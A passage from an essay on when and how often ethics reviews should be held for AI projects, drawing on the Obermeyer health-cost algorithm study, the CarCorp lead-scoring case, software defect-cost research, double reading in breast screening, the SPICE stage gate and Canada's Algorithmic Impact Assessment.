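USAID intends the scores to help people think, and warns that a team with a high total may still need to return to the questions. An organisation that wants to use scores for approval could make a few items compulsory, so that a "no" on testing for bias would stop a project whatever its total. ALTAI avoids part of the problem by rating the seven requirements separately, but a single rating for fairness still covers many questions, and the team decides how much one bad answer should lower it.

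### A checklist for reviewers from October 2026

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers a more recent checklist, part of a training course the two developed at the French research centre CEA-Saclay. The version for reviewers opens with six questions about context, such as who will use the system, whom it will affect and what technology readiness level the project should reach by its end. Reviewers then go through three questions on each of ALTAI's seven requirements, such as whether human supervisors can override the system and whether the data represent all relevant groups fairly. A question about hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI can make up, updates the list for newer systems.

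In Prégent and Grinbaum's main exercises, participants pick out the most serious issues and propose no more than eight measures to deal with them. This limit makes people who would otherwise recommend dozens of safeguards decide which matter most and defend their choice. Prégent and Grinbaum don't score the answers. With a scored list, participants would never have to compare one item with another.

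None of the list's 27 questions is directly about whether the model predicts the right quantity, so reviewers of the hospital project could answer them all without discussing medical bills. The list also has no question about whether a project should go ahead, although the trainers let participants recommend abandoning the project if they explain why no measure would be enough.

Prégent and Grinbaum tried the course in eleven sessions between April and October 2026. About 430 people took part, more than half of them engineering students at a single event. The trainers observed informally and did not measure what participants learned. They noticed that people with legal backgrounds soon turned to privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers started with technical robustness and safety. Technical experts sometimes focused on one problem and neglected the rest. The participants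 were discussing fictional cases in a classroom, but if the same pattern holds in real reviews, a new panel could raise different issues from the same checklist, which supports Lavin and colleagues' reason for repeating it.

### Which questions should change

Some questions depend on what a team has made so far. A team can't compare a model's error rates before the model exists, and it is awkward to start planning for consent after collecting the data. *Ethics by Design* (2025), a framework for AI in medical imaging, therefore has different questions for each stage. It has developers check during data collection whether the dataset includes diverse demographic groups, and before deployment how they have assessed the risks. The Alan Turing Institute's fairness self-assessment similarly links particular kinds of bias to particular steps of a project.

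Other questions can keep the same wording throughout. The interview guide in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes general questions for every participant at every stage, changing only the name of the stage. Examples include who should take ownership of the key decisions and what the participant would do differently. Questions about what a system is for and whom it could harm are just as easy to repeat.

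The same checklist question can need a different answer at a later stage. The first version of the braking system that Borg and colleagues studied learned only from computer-generated images, so it raised no privacy concerns. The next version would also learn from real images, which inevitably include people's faces, and a later one would upload data from customers' cars every night. A team that considered privacy only for the first version would have recorded no problem, which would have been wrong for the next version.

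Questions that change from stage to stage often depend on earlier answers. Under the fairness checklist, a team sets its criteria at the define stage, tests the system against them at the prototype and build stages, and monitors whether the system meets them after release. Reviewers at the later stages have nothing to test against if the team never sets criteria, and if it sets the wrong ones, the system can pass every later test and still be unfair.

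Separate questions for each stage can also keep newcomers from reopening an early decision. Madaio and colleagues partly guard against this by sending a team back to the define items if its data or design departs from what it defined. They also have teams revisit all earlier stages' items once the system is in use. But the hospital's model would match its definition, so before launch the team would have to rely on user tests or on consulting patients and experts to expose the mistake. A panel could reduce this risk by starting every review by discussing a few fixed questions, such as what the system is for, whom it could harm and what has changed since the last meeting.

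## How a decision in the specification becomes bias in use

The case for asking about harm while a team is still writing its specification depends on four premises. Some harms follow from the team's choice of what to predict, which data to use and whose data they are. Reviewers can foresee those harms when the team makes the choice. Changing the choice later is harder. Reviewers have the power to change it. Early review loses much of its advantage if any of these premises is false. If nobody could have foreseen a harm, for example, the panel would miss it at the first meeting however carefully it used the checklist.

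The health study that Lavin and colleagues cite in support of early review gives strong evidence for the first premise, that the choice of target can cause bias. It gives indirect evidence for the second, that reviewers could have foreseen the bias.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically. The hospital referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

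Outside researchers can rarely examine how such tools work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this tool's input data, its scores, and the quantity its makers had trained it to predict, which was a patient's total medical costs over the year. They compared the scores with the medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

Their test of fairness was that patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, the tool passes when

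E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E means the average for patients of that race with that score. The result depends on which outcome Y stands for. When Y was medical costs, the tool roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. When Y was health, the tool failed. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements pointed the same way. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

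Both results can be true because Black patients' bills were, on average, $1,801 a year lower than those of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that each chronic condition adds $2,500 a year to a White patient's bills and $2,000 to a Black patient's. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same $10,000 score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Making the model more accurate won't help, because its cost predictions are already correct.

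To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles such as transport and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and the way some doctors perceive Black patients. A lack of insurance doesn't explain it, because all the patients in the study were insured.

### What changing the label did

The study's best-known figure, that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a White patient above the threshold with a Black patient below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance, so the 46.5 per cent shows how large the gap was rather than what a better label can achieve.

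To find that out, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, which left out race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 per cent.

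| Label | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of avoidable costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Black patients' share of the top group nearly doubled when the label changed from total costs to chronic conditions. Nothing else about the model changed, so this is the study's best evidence that the choice of label can cause bias by itself.

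A team comparing the models on overall performance would have seen little sign of the bias. The model trained on total costs was even slightly better at finding patients with avoidable costs than the one trained on chronic conditions. If the hospital switched to the chronic-conditions model, the patients in the top group would account for a smaller share of its spending, so an organisation that runs the programme mainly to save money has a reason to keep total costs as the label. The panel can't choose between the labels from data alone, because it first has to decide what the programme is for.

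Doctors did little to correct the tool's choices. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference may be due to chance, according to the study's own test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have given 26.9 per cent.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its own national data. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

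(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 ≈ 0.84

This is the source of the claim that a new label reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

### A late correction that worked

The label caused the bias, but replacing the label in a finished product removed 84 per cent of that bias, which makes the study awkward evidence for early review. An early correction would still have helped the patients whom the programme passed over in the meantime, but the study doesn't measure whether it would also have been cheaper.

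The late correction is limited evidence. The 84 per cent comes from a single measure on existing records. When the paper appeared, the manufacturer was still planning to put a better predictor into a future version, so the paper doesn't show whether any patient received different care. It also doesn't record what the manufacturer's staff discussed when they chose the label. They may have held no ethics review, or one that approved of predicting costs.

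Bias can also come from the choice of population. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations, gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passed through the skin. It had the right target but performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers relied mainly on data from White patients. A review panel could foresee this by asking who is in the data. If it didn't, the team could still find the fault later by comparing the device's readings with true oxygen levels in each group.

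A wrong target is harder to discover by testing, because the model may predict it very well. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues warn that no basic check will reveal the problem and that a person has to state what the ideal target would be. In their work with dozens of organisations, they also found wrong targets far more often than unrepresentative data. Those organisations aren't a random sample, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a good argument for having people ask questions as well as run tests. It doesn't show when they should ask them, and the playbook begins with a list of algorithms an organisation already uses or is developing.

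### The question that would have exposed the fault

Two common checklist questions are whether a model uses race and whether it is equally accurate for different groups. The hospital's tool would have passed both, because it did not use race and it predicted costs with roughly equal accuracy across groups.

The playbook offers a better question: what should the algorithm ideally predict, and what does it actually predict? The answer has to name a specific variable, because "risk" alone would not tell a review panel what the tool predicts. In the playbook's imaginary example, a team leader says that a tool predicts "risk" and is confused when asked for more detail. Only the developer's promotional material shows that the tool predicts medical spending over the next year.

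Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus suggest a useful follow-up in a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's data science course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A team with no data on patients' access to care should work out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity affects access. In this case, a team that took those two steps would find the gap in bills.

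To check that reasoning, the reviewers would have needed linked records of each patient's bills, diagnoses and race, and preferably some test results. They could then have compared the bills of Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the $1,801 gap. The calculation doesn't involve the algorithm, so a team with the right records could do it before training a model. The reviewers might have raised the problem without any data, since researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

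This is a good argument that reviewers could have foreseen the bias, but it benefits from hindsight. Predicting costs was normal across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar tools. Many of the people involved knew the field well, and all of them had access to the published research. The choice also seemed reasonable, because sicker patients do cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. A panel from the same profession could have asked about the target, heard that sick people have high bills, and accepted that answer. A checklist would have to ask for the comparison between groups to prevent this.

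Reviewers also had no standard procedure for checking a target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) still leaves protocols for judging whether a target is valid to future work, but it suggests two tests. A team can check whether the proposed target predicts other outcomes it should be related to, or train trial models on several possible targets and compare their bias before choosing one. The second test is essentially the experiment that Obermeyer and colleagues ran on labels, moved to the start of the project.

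Both tests need real data. A team that follows Lavin and colleagues may work with simulated data until Level 4. At Level 2 its panel could raise a suspicion based on published research, but it might have to wait until Level 4 to check it. This is one reason to hold the main ethics conversation at Level 4, provided the team is still willing to change its target by then.

A careful panel will find some mismatch in almost any target. The hospital's programme exists to help the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes this as a common problem, in which decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under different choices, while developers predict what will actually happen. Even the count of chronic conditions is a proxy, because a patient who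 rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The panel therefore has to judge whether the mismatch is worse for some groups than others, and how much of a difference it will accept.

The questions also have to come from people who can change the target. The hospital bought its tool, so the manufacturer had chosen the target before the hospital could review anything. A buyer can first object when it decides whether to buy, and it then depends on the manufacturer to say exactly what the tool predicts.

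### When the target changes after the review

The argument for early review assumes that a team chooses its target at a particular moment, when a panel can examine the choice. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project where the target kept changing. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector, and conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes.

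The project was for a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells these details, known as leads, to dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Its staff defined quality differently, but they agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the plan was to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each person.

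That plan failed because few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads. The scores came as ranges, which different suppliers divided differently. The business analysts pointed out that, according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. This made the task much simpler, so the team set out to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500.

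The definition of a good lead had changed from a person a particular dealer would finance to anyone with a score above 500. Almost everyone looking for a loan had some chance of reaching a dealer under the original plan, but after the change, people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed people like them before.

The original plan was not clearly fairer, however. A model built to that plan would have learned from the dealers' past decisions and could have repeated their prejudices. The new target might have led dealers to consider people they would previously have ignored. Passi and Barocas think the choice depends on whether one cares more about giving each person a chance of a loan or about correcting dealers' biases. Reviewers could foresee both effects and still disagree about which target to approve.

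The team never explicitly debated the ethics of any of this. Its decisions were shaped by the data it had, the cost of getting more and the needs of the business. For example, it considered buying better data from the credit agency Experian but decided against it, partly because it would have had to pay before finding out whether the data helped. Its best models did only slightly better than a coin toss on people whose scores were close to 500, and the company halted the project.

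A panel that reviewed CarCorp's original plan would have discussed the dealers' preferences. It would have had no reason to discuss people with scores below 500, because the team introduced that threshold later to get around a problem with the data. To catch the change, the panel would have had to meet again when the team chose the new target. Repeating a review can therefore be useful even if the panel stays the same. The example also suggests repeating the review whenever the target changes, since this can happen between scheduled reviews.

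Passi and Barocas chose this project because it showed the work of defining a problem especially clearly, though they saw similar things in several others. The company never deployed the model, so the case shows how a target can drift but provides no evidence that the drift harmed anyone. Passi and Barocas don't describe an ethics review at the company, so their account doesn't show whether one would have made a difference.

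Some harms are easier to foresee because they are part of the goal. Passi and Barocas mention universities that predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A university can then split the money for one poor student's full scholarship into smaller discounts that attract several wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees. A panel could object to that after reading a one-line description of the project. CarCorp's goal of better leads and the hospital's goal of helping the sickest patients sound harmless, and a panel would have to look at how each team measured its goal to find anything wrong.

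Lavin and colleagues accept that there are also problems at the other extreme, which no panel could predict from a specification. A supplier might change the format of its data without warning, or an outside event might change how customers behave. To catch such problems, they propose running the system in "shadow mode" for a while before release, which means feeding it real data without relying on the results. The hospital's tool didn't have this kind of problem, since the gap in spending existed long before anyone built the tool.

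### What professionals say about early review

For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners involved in designing, developing or governing AI systems. The dissertation concludes that fair AI depends partly on building ethics into the design process early. The interviewees described organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection and did little to enforce their own standards.

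These interviews record opinions and do not measure the effect of starting ethics review early, since Malone-Gawu did not compare projects that started it early with projects that started it late. Nine people are also too few to show how widespread a view is. Their opinions may not be independent of the earlier evidence either, since the study by Obermeyer and colleagues is well known in the field and the dissertation cites it as an example of biased AI.

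Practitioners are a better source on their own working conditions, which they see every day. The practitioners Malone-Gawu interviewed said that a team's early intention to design responsibly weakens under vague policies and rapid development. If this is common, a team may sincerely promise at its first review to compare patient groups and then never do so unless somebody at a later review asks to see the results.

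## Whether early review beats late review, and what repetition adds

The case for early review assumes that decisions get harder to change as a project goes on. Most software engineers would find this obvious. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of a small group of professional engineers about eleven common rules of their trade. The engineers agreed most with the rule that mistakes in the requirements cost least to fix early in development and most once the software is in use.

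### The rising cost curve

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, reported the pattern in 1976 and made it famous in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Data from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies suggested that the cost of fixing a fault could rise a hundredfold before the software reached the customer. The usual explanation is that mistakes spread. One wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions that somebody then has to redo. Boehm found that the cost rose less steeply in small projects.

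Menzies and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the rule and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm. A report on NASA projects listed nine studies in its support, but only Boehm's used real project data, and four of the entries were fictitious examples. Some later evidence does support the rule. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM, for instance, said that faults in large projects cost more than a hundred times as much to fix after delivery, though they didn't publish their data.

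The researchers then ran their own test on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged the stage at which each defect entered the product, the stage at which they removed it, and the time they spent. The table gives the times for defects that entered at the requirements stage.

| Stage at which the team removed the defect | Median time (minutes) | Time that nine in ten fixes stayed within (minutes) |
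|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The last two rows are higher, but the times varied so much between defects that the differences were not statistically significant. Only one of the pairs of stages compared showed a clear rise, which was threefold. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate increase late in a project, but not with one close to a hundredfold.

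These projects were favourable cases. Half of them lasted about two months or less, and all used a development method that strongly emphasises removing defects early. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the method. The logs also stop before delivery, so they omit faults that customers found. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies had reported steep rises well before delivery, so the newer data should have shown them too. They conclude that the rule cannot be assumed to hold everywhere, and suggest that it may still hold for very large systems.

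### Whether an ethical fault behaves like a software defect

In these logs, a defect was anything a team had to change to make the product correct. A hospital model that predicts spending, as its specification requires, is correct in this sense, so nobody would log its target as a defect. Unlike an engineer who finds a crash, a reviewer who objects to that target has to persuade colleagues that it is a problem, and the people who chose it may have a sound business reason to keep it. Persuading them could take months, even if changing the target took an afternoon.

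The technical work may be easy at any stage. In the patient-ranking study, the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label of a finished product while keeping its data and inputs. Collecting new data takes more work, because a team that has measured mostly one group of patients has to recruit others, get their consent and measure them too. Menzies and colleagues draw a similar distinction in large engineering projects. They think a bad decision about the basic design of an aircraft carrier may still be too expensive to reverse, while the teams that write software for its radar displays can revise their work more easily.

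Organisations also make commitments as a project advances. By the time the hospital model is ready, managers may have promised savings and signed a contract, and nurses may have planned their work around the scores. A count of minutes spent on repairs doesn't include these commitments.

The most important difference is that an ethical fault can hurt people for as long as the faulty system stays in use. A repair after launch would not help the patients already passed over, even if it took no more effort than a repair before launch. This is a better argument for early review than Boehm's curve because it doesn't depend on the cost of repairs, though it does assume that reviewers can recognise the problem early.

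They can't always do so, and Lavin and colleagues accept this for some technical decisions. For example, they want a team to decide at Level 6 whether to run the model in the cloud, on the customer's own computers or in some other way, because the requirements are still uncertain before then and a later change could delay the release. Lavin and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to ethics, but it fits there as well.

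### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, control has become slow and expensive. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this dilemma to AI and quotes his shorter version, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

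Collingridge was writing about whole technologies and the societies that adopt them, so applying his dilemma to a single project is an analogy, though a close one. At the first review, the hospital team can change its target by rewriting a sentence, but it has no results to show that the target is wrong. Just before launch, it has error rates for every group of patients, but a contract and a deadline make the target harder to change. With only an early review, the team has to rely on foresight. If it reviews only at the end, fixing a problem depends on the organisation's willingness to undo its own work. Doing both lets the team act first on what it can foresee and later on what it has learned.

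The dilemma is weaker for some harms than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, notes that a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine still emits known pollutants, and regulators can predict their effects without fully understanding the engine. The hospital's model was also new, but researchers already knew about the spending gap that caused its bias, so an early panel had a fair chance of spotting the bias.

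Risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation are among the article's examples of risks that are harder to manage. The neuropathology team's worry that doctors would feed the system the slides they found hardest was one such risk. Reviewers can suspect such a problem in advance, as that team did, but they need to watch people use the system to know whether it is serious.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers quote the dilemma and pay much less attention to the remedies. He wanted people to keep several options open and to prefer decisions they could later correct. A hospital could follow this advice by collecting diagnoses and test results from the start, even if its first model used only bills, and by buying the tool on a short contract. Both steps would make the fault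 easier to fix, even if nobody had foreseen it.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) gives governments similar advice on AI policy. It recommends treating policies as provisional, with ways to revise or withdraw them built in from the outset. It also warns that an early intervention can set a course that is hard to correct through later regulation. An early ethics approval could have the same effect on a project if everyone afterwards treated it as final.

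### An invented example

Suppose a project has one serious ethical problem and three reviews. As evidence accumulates, the panel becomes more likely to notice the problem, but the problem is less likely to still be fixable.

| Review | Chance of noticing the problem | Chance of fixing it once noticed | Chance of a repair if this is the only review | Contribution if all three take place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
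| First | 10% | 90% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Second | 30% | 60% | 18% | 16.2% |
| Third | 60% | 30% | 18% | 11.3% |
| All three | | | | 36.5% |

A single review has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent chance of leading to a repair if it comes first, and an 18 per cent chance if it comes second or third. When all three are held, the second panel matters only if the first missed the problem, so it adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 16.2 per cent. The third adds 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 11.3 per cent. The total is about 37 per cent, roughly twice the chance from the best single review. This assumes that each panel judges independently and that the team gets only one attempt at a repair.

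The early review does worst on its own because its panel is so unlikely to notice the problem. If a better question raised the panel's chance of noticing it above 20 per cent, the early review would beat either of the later reviews. Above about 41 per cent, it would beat all three original reviews combined. A good early question might help that much with a well-documented harm such as the gap in medical bills, but probably not with a harm that depends on how users behave.

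Repetition adds much less if the later panels learn nothing new. If each panel had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the problem, the three together would repair it 17 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the second review alone in the original example. The later meetings therefore need test results, user feedback or reviewers who know something the first panel didn't.

The second and third panels also need to answer the questions again. If they copy the first panel's answers, the chance of a repair stays at 9 per cent. If they are as likely to copy as not, the chance is about 23 per cent.

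Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. The three panels together have a 75 per cent chance of noticing the problem, but it survives in about half of the cases where they do. If the team could send work back easily enough to keep the chance of fixing a noticed problem at 90 per cent throughout, the total would rise from 37 to 67 per cent. In this example, making it easy to send work back adds slightly more than the second and third reviews did, which raised the total from 9 to 37 per cent.

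### What happens when people look twice

No organisation has published real figures for these probabilities in AI ethics, but researchers have studied repeated checks elsewhere. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) planted a known number of faults in a document and gave it to nine independent teams. In research on this technique, one team of three found 35 per cent of the faults, while nine teams together found up to 78 per cent.

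That is a large gain, but smaller than it would be if every fault were equally easy to find and the teams' mistakes were unrelated. In that case, nine teams that each found 35 per cent would together find 1 − 0.65⁹, or about 98 per cent. The shortfall suggests that some faults were hard for every team to find. Ethics panels from the same profession probably share blind spots too, so the 37 per cent in the invented example is optimistic unless the panels really differ.

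Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger (2001) had 31 student teams inspect a requirements document for faults, then inspect it again. The benefits of the second inspection were significantly smaller than those of the first, but still outweighed its cost for most teams. A later ethics review might do better than these second inspections, because it can draw on evidence that didn't exist at the first review, or worse, because ethical problems are harder to agree on than faults in a document.

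Breast screening provides more precise figures, because doctors can eventually check who was right. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 mammograms in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one, and the second didn't know what the first had decided. The first readers recalled 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 did not. The second reading therefore found 13 per cent more cancers, but with more than six false alarms for each cancer found, compared with fewer than four in the first reading.

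An ethics panel raises a false alarm when it sends a team to investigate a harm that turns out not to exist. This wastes time, and a team that has investigated several false alarms may take the next warning less seriously. Ethics panels also lack a confirmatory test like a biopsy, so when a team and its reviewers disagree about whether an objection was worthwhile, often nobody can settle the matter.

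*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined whether later reviewers copy earlier ones, using records of 1.1 million women in England. Some screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, while others hid it. When the first reader recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second agreed in an estimated 74.7 per cent of cases if they could see the decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. The centres may have differed in other ways, so hiding the decision may not explain the whole difference.

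When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of women, whether or not they had seen the first reader's decision. So the study offers evidence that people follow an earlier reviewer who raises a concern, but not that they follow one who raises none. Following a reviewer who raises no concern is the greater danger with a completed ethics checklist. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) also studied the influence of a negative verdict, in a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 computer science papers. Reviewers who knew that another venue had rejected a paper tended to underrate it, especially its quality.

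An earlier approval may still make an ethics panel less watchful. The panel can skip a question because the form already contains an answer, whereas a radiologist has to look at the image whatever a colleague decided. The screening and peer review studies don't measure whether earlier approval has this effect, so they aren't proof of it.

As a simple precaution, each panel can answer the main questions before reading the previous answers, then compare the two sets and discuss the differences. New members still get the history they need, which is the purpose of the TRL Card, but only after they have answered for themselves.

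Coolen and colleagues also mention that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would check after them. In a project with ten reviews, the first panel may take less care because nine more will follow.

The reviews would also take 50 person-hours if five people spent an hour on the list at each of the ten levels of Lavin and colleagues. A team with a 21-question list would write 210 answers, many of them identical to the previous ones. People who have read the same answer five times will probably give it little attention the sixth time, even if a change in the project has made it wrong. This is another reason to discuss only a few fixed questions at every review and save the full list for when the data, the target or the intended users change.

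### A balloon, a hose and a stage gate

The best-documented case of an ethical review at a project gate comes from climate engineering. In 2010 British public research funders approved SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project to study whether people could cool the Earth by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. As a first test, its scientists planned to float a balloon one kilometre above an airfield and pump a small amount of water up a hose. The results would help them design a system to reach 20 kilometres.

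The universities' ethics reviews approved the test with little or no comment, according to Owen (2014), in *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris*. The funders had decided to release the money for it only after a stage gate, a gated review by an independent panel that would advise them. Richard Owen, a researcher on responsible innovation, drew up the panel's five criteria:

1. The test is safe.
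2. It complies with the regulations.
3. The team has a clear plan for explaining the project to the public.
4. The team has described the possible future uses and their effects, and will review them as it learns more.
5. The team has ways to find out what the public and other interested groups think of those uses.

The panel met in June 2011. It had two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer who knew about high-altitude balloons, and an adviser to an environmental organisation. The panel approved the test on safety and regulations but wanted more work on the other three criteria. In September the funders postponed the flight. On the same day they received a letter from more than 50 campaign groups, who called for it to be cancelled and feared that the project would distract governments from cutting emissions.

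While the team was working on the remaining criteria, its leader learned that one of the mentors at the funding workshop had applied for a patent on the balloon and hose. The application, submitted just before the workshop, named two of the project's scientists as inventors. The main funder later found no breach of its conflict-of-interest rules, but the discovery raised doubts about people's motives. The team cancelled the flight in May 2012.

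SPICE is good evidence that a second review can raise issues that an earlier one passed over. The university committees had considered a harmless experiment with water, while the gate panel also considered its purpose. The panel had different members and asked different questions, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the universities had gone through their original forms again. The funders could also use the gate to withhold money for the flight, about £500,000 of a £1.6 million grant, without ending the whole project.

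It is less clear how much the gate contributed to the cancellation. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a case study for Britain's official assessment of university research, credits the framework behind the criteria with the withdrawal of the test. Such case studies are written to show the impact of research, and this one describes its authors' own framework. Owen, who also helped create it, gives a fuller account in which the campaigners' letter and the patent mattered too. A company reviewing an AI product in private would not be under pressure from such a letter.

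People can also disagree about whether the cancellation was a success. The test's direct risk was negligible, and almost all the participants in discussion groups set up after the panel's recommendations were willing in principle to let it go ahead. Very few were comfortable with using the technology on the climate. Someone who judges the test by its own effects could call the objection a false alarm, but others could call it a timely warning because of what the test might lead to.

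Owen's main regret was that the review came too late. The panel could still delay the balloon in June 2011, but the funders told it at the start of the meeting that it could not discuss whether they should have paid for SPICE at all. He thinks the process would have been much better if the funders had applied the same ideas at a planning workshop in 2009 and at the 2010 event where they chose the projects.

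## Who requires repeated reviews, and whether they take place

The SPICE panel could delay the balloon because the funders had decided to hear its advice before releasing the money. An organisation that adopts the framework of Lavin and colleagues gives no outsider that kind of power, and outsiders would not know if it skipped a review. Some governments and companies do require their own staff to repeat reviews, but evidence that people follow these rules is much harder to find than the rules themselves.

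### Canada's double assessment

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, introduced in 2019, covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. The instructions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, set out duties at four points in a project.

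| Point in the project | What the department should do |
|---|---|
| Concept | Consult its lawyers |
| Start of design | Complete the assessment for the first time, to learn which safeguards the system will need |
| Before production | Complete it again for the system as built, and publish the result |
| In use | Review and update it on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change |

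The Secretariat wants the second assessment so that the published answers describe the system the department actually built. It wants later updates because people can't fully anticipate risks during development. Both reasons hold even if the same people answer every time, so the Canadian rule does not depend on Lavin and colleagues' argument about changing panels.

The 2024 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and release the assessment before production and to keep it up to date afterwards. The advice to begin at the start of design comes from the questionnaire's instructions, which have less force than the directive. A department that filled in the form once, just before launch, would miss much of the benefit but could still satisfy the directive's clause on assessment. The only early step the directive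 itself requires is consulting lawyers.

The Secretariat recommends that people from several disciplines answer the questions together. Earlier assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may have known little about law or human rights, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, a draft from November 2024, assigns responsibility for the assessment to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another senior official named by the head of the department. The Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance across government.

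The answers produce a risk score of up to 169 points and a mitigation score of up to 77. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it takes 15 per cent off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25 per cent) to Level IV (above 75 per cent). Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more human involvement in decisions. Peer review by outside experts begins at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

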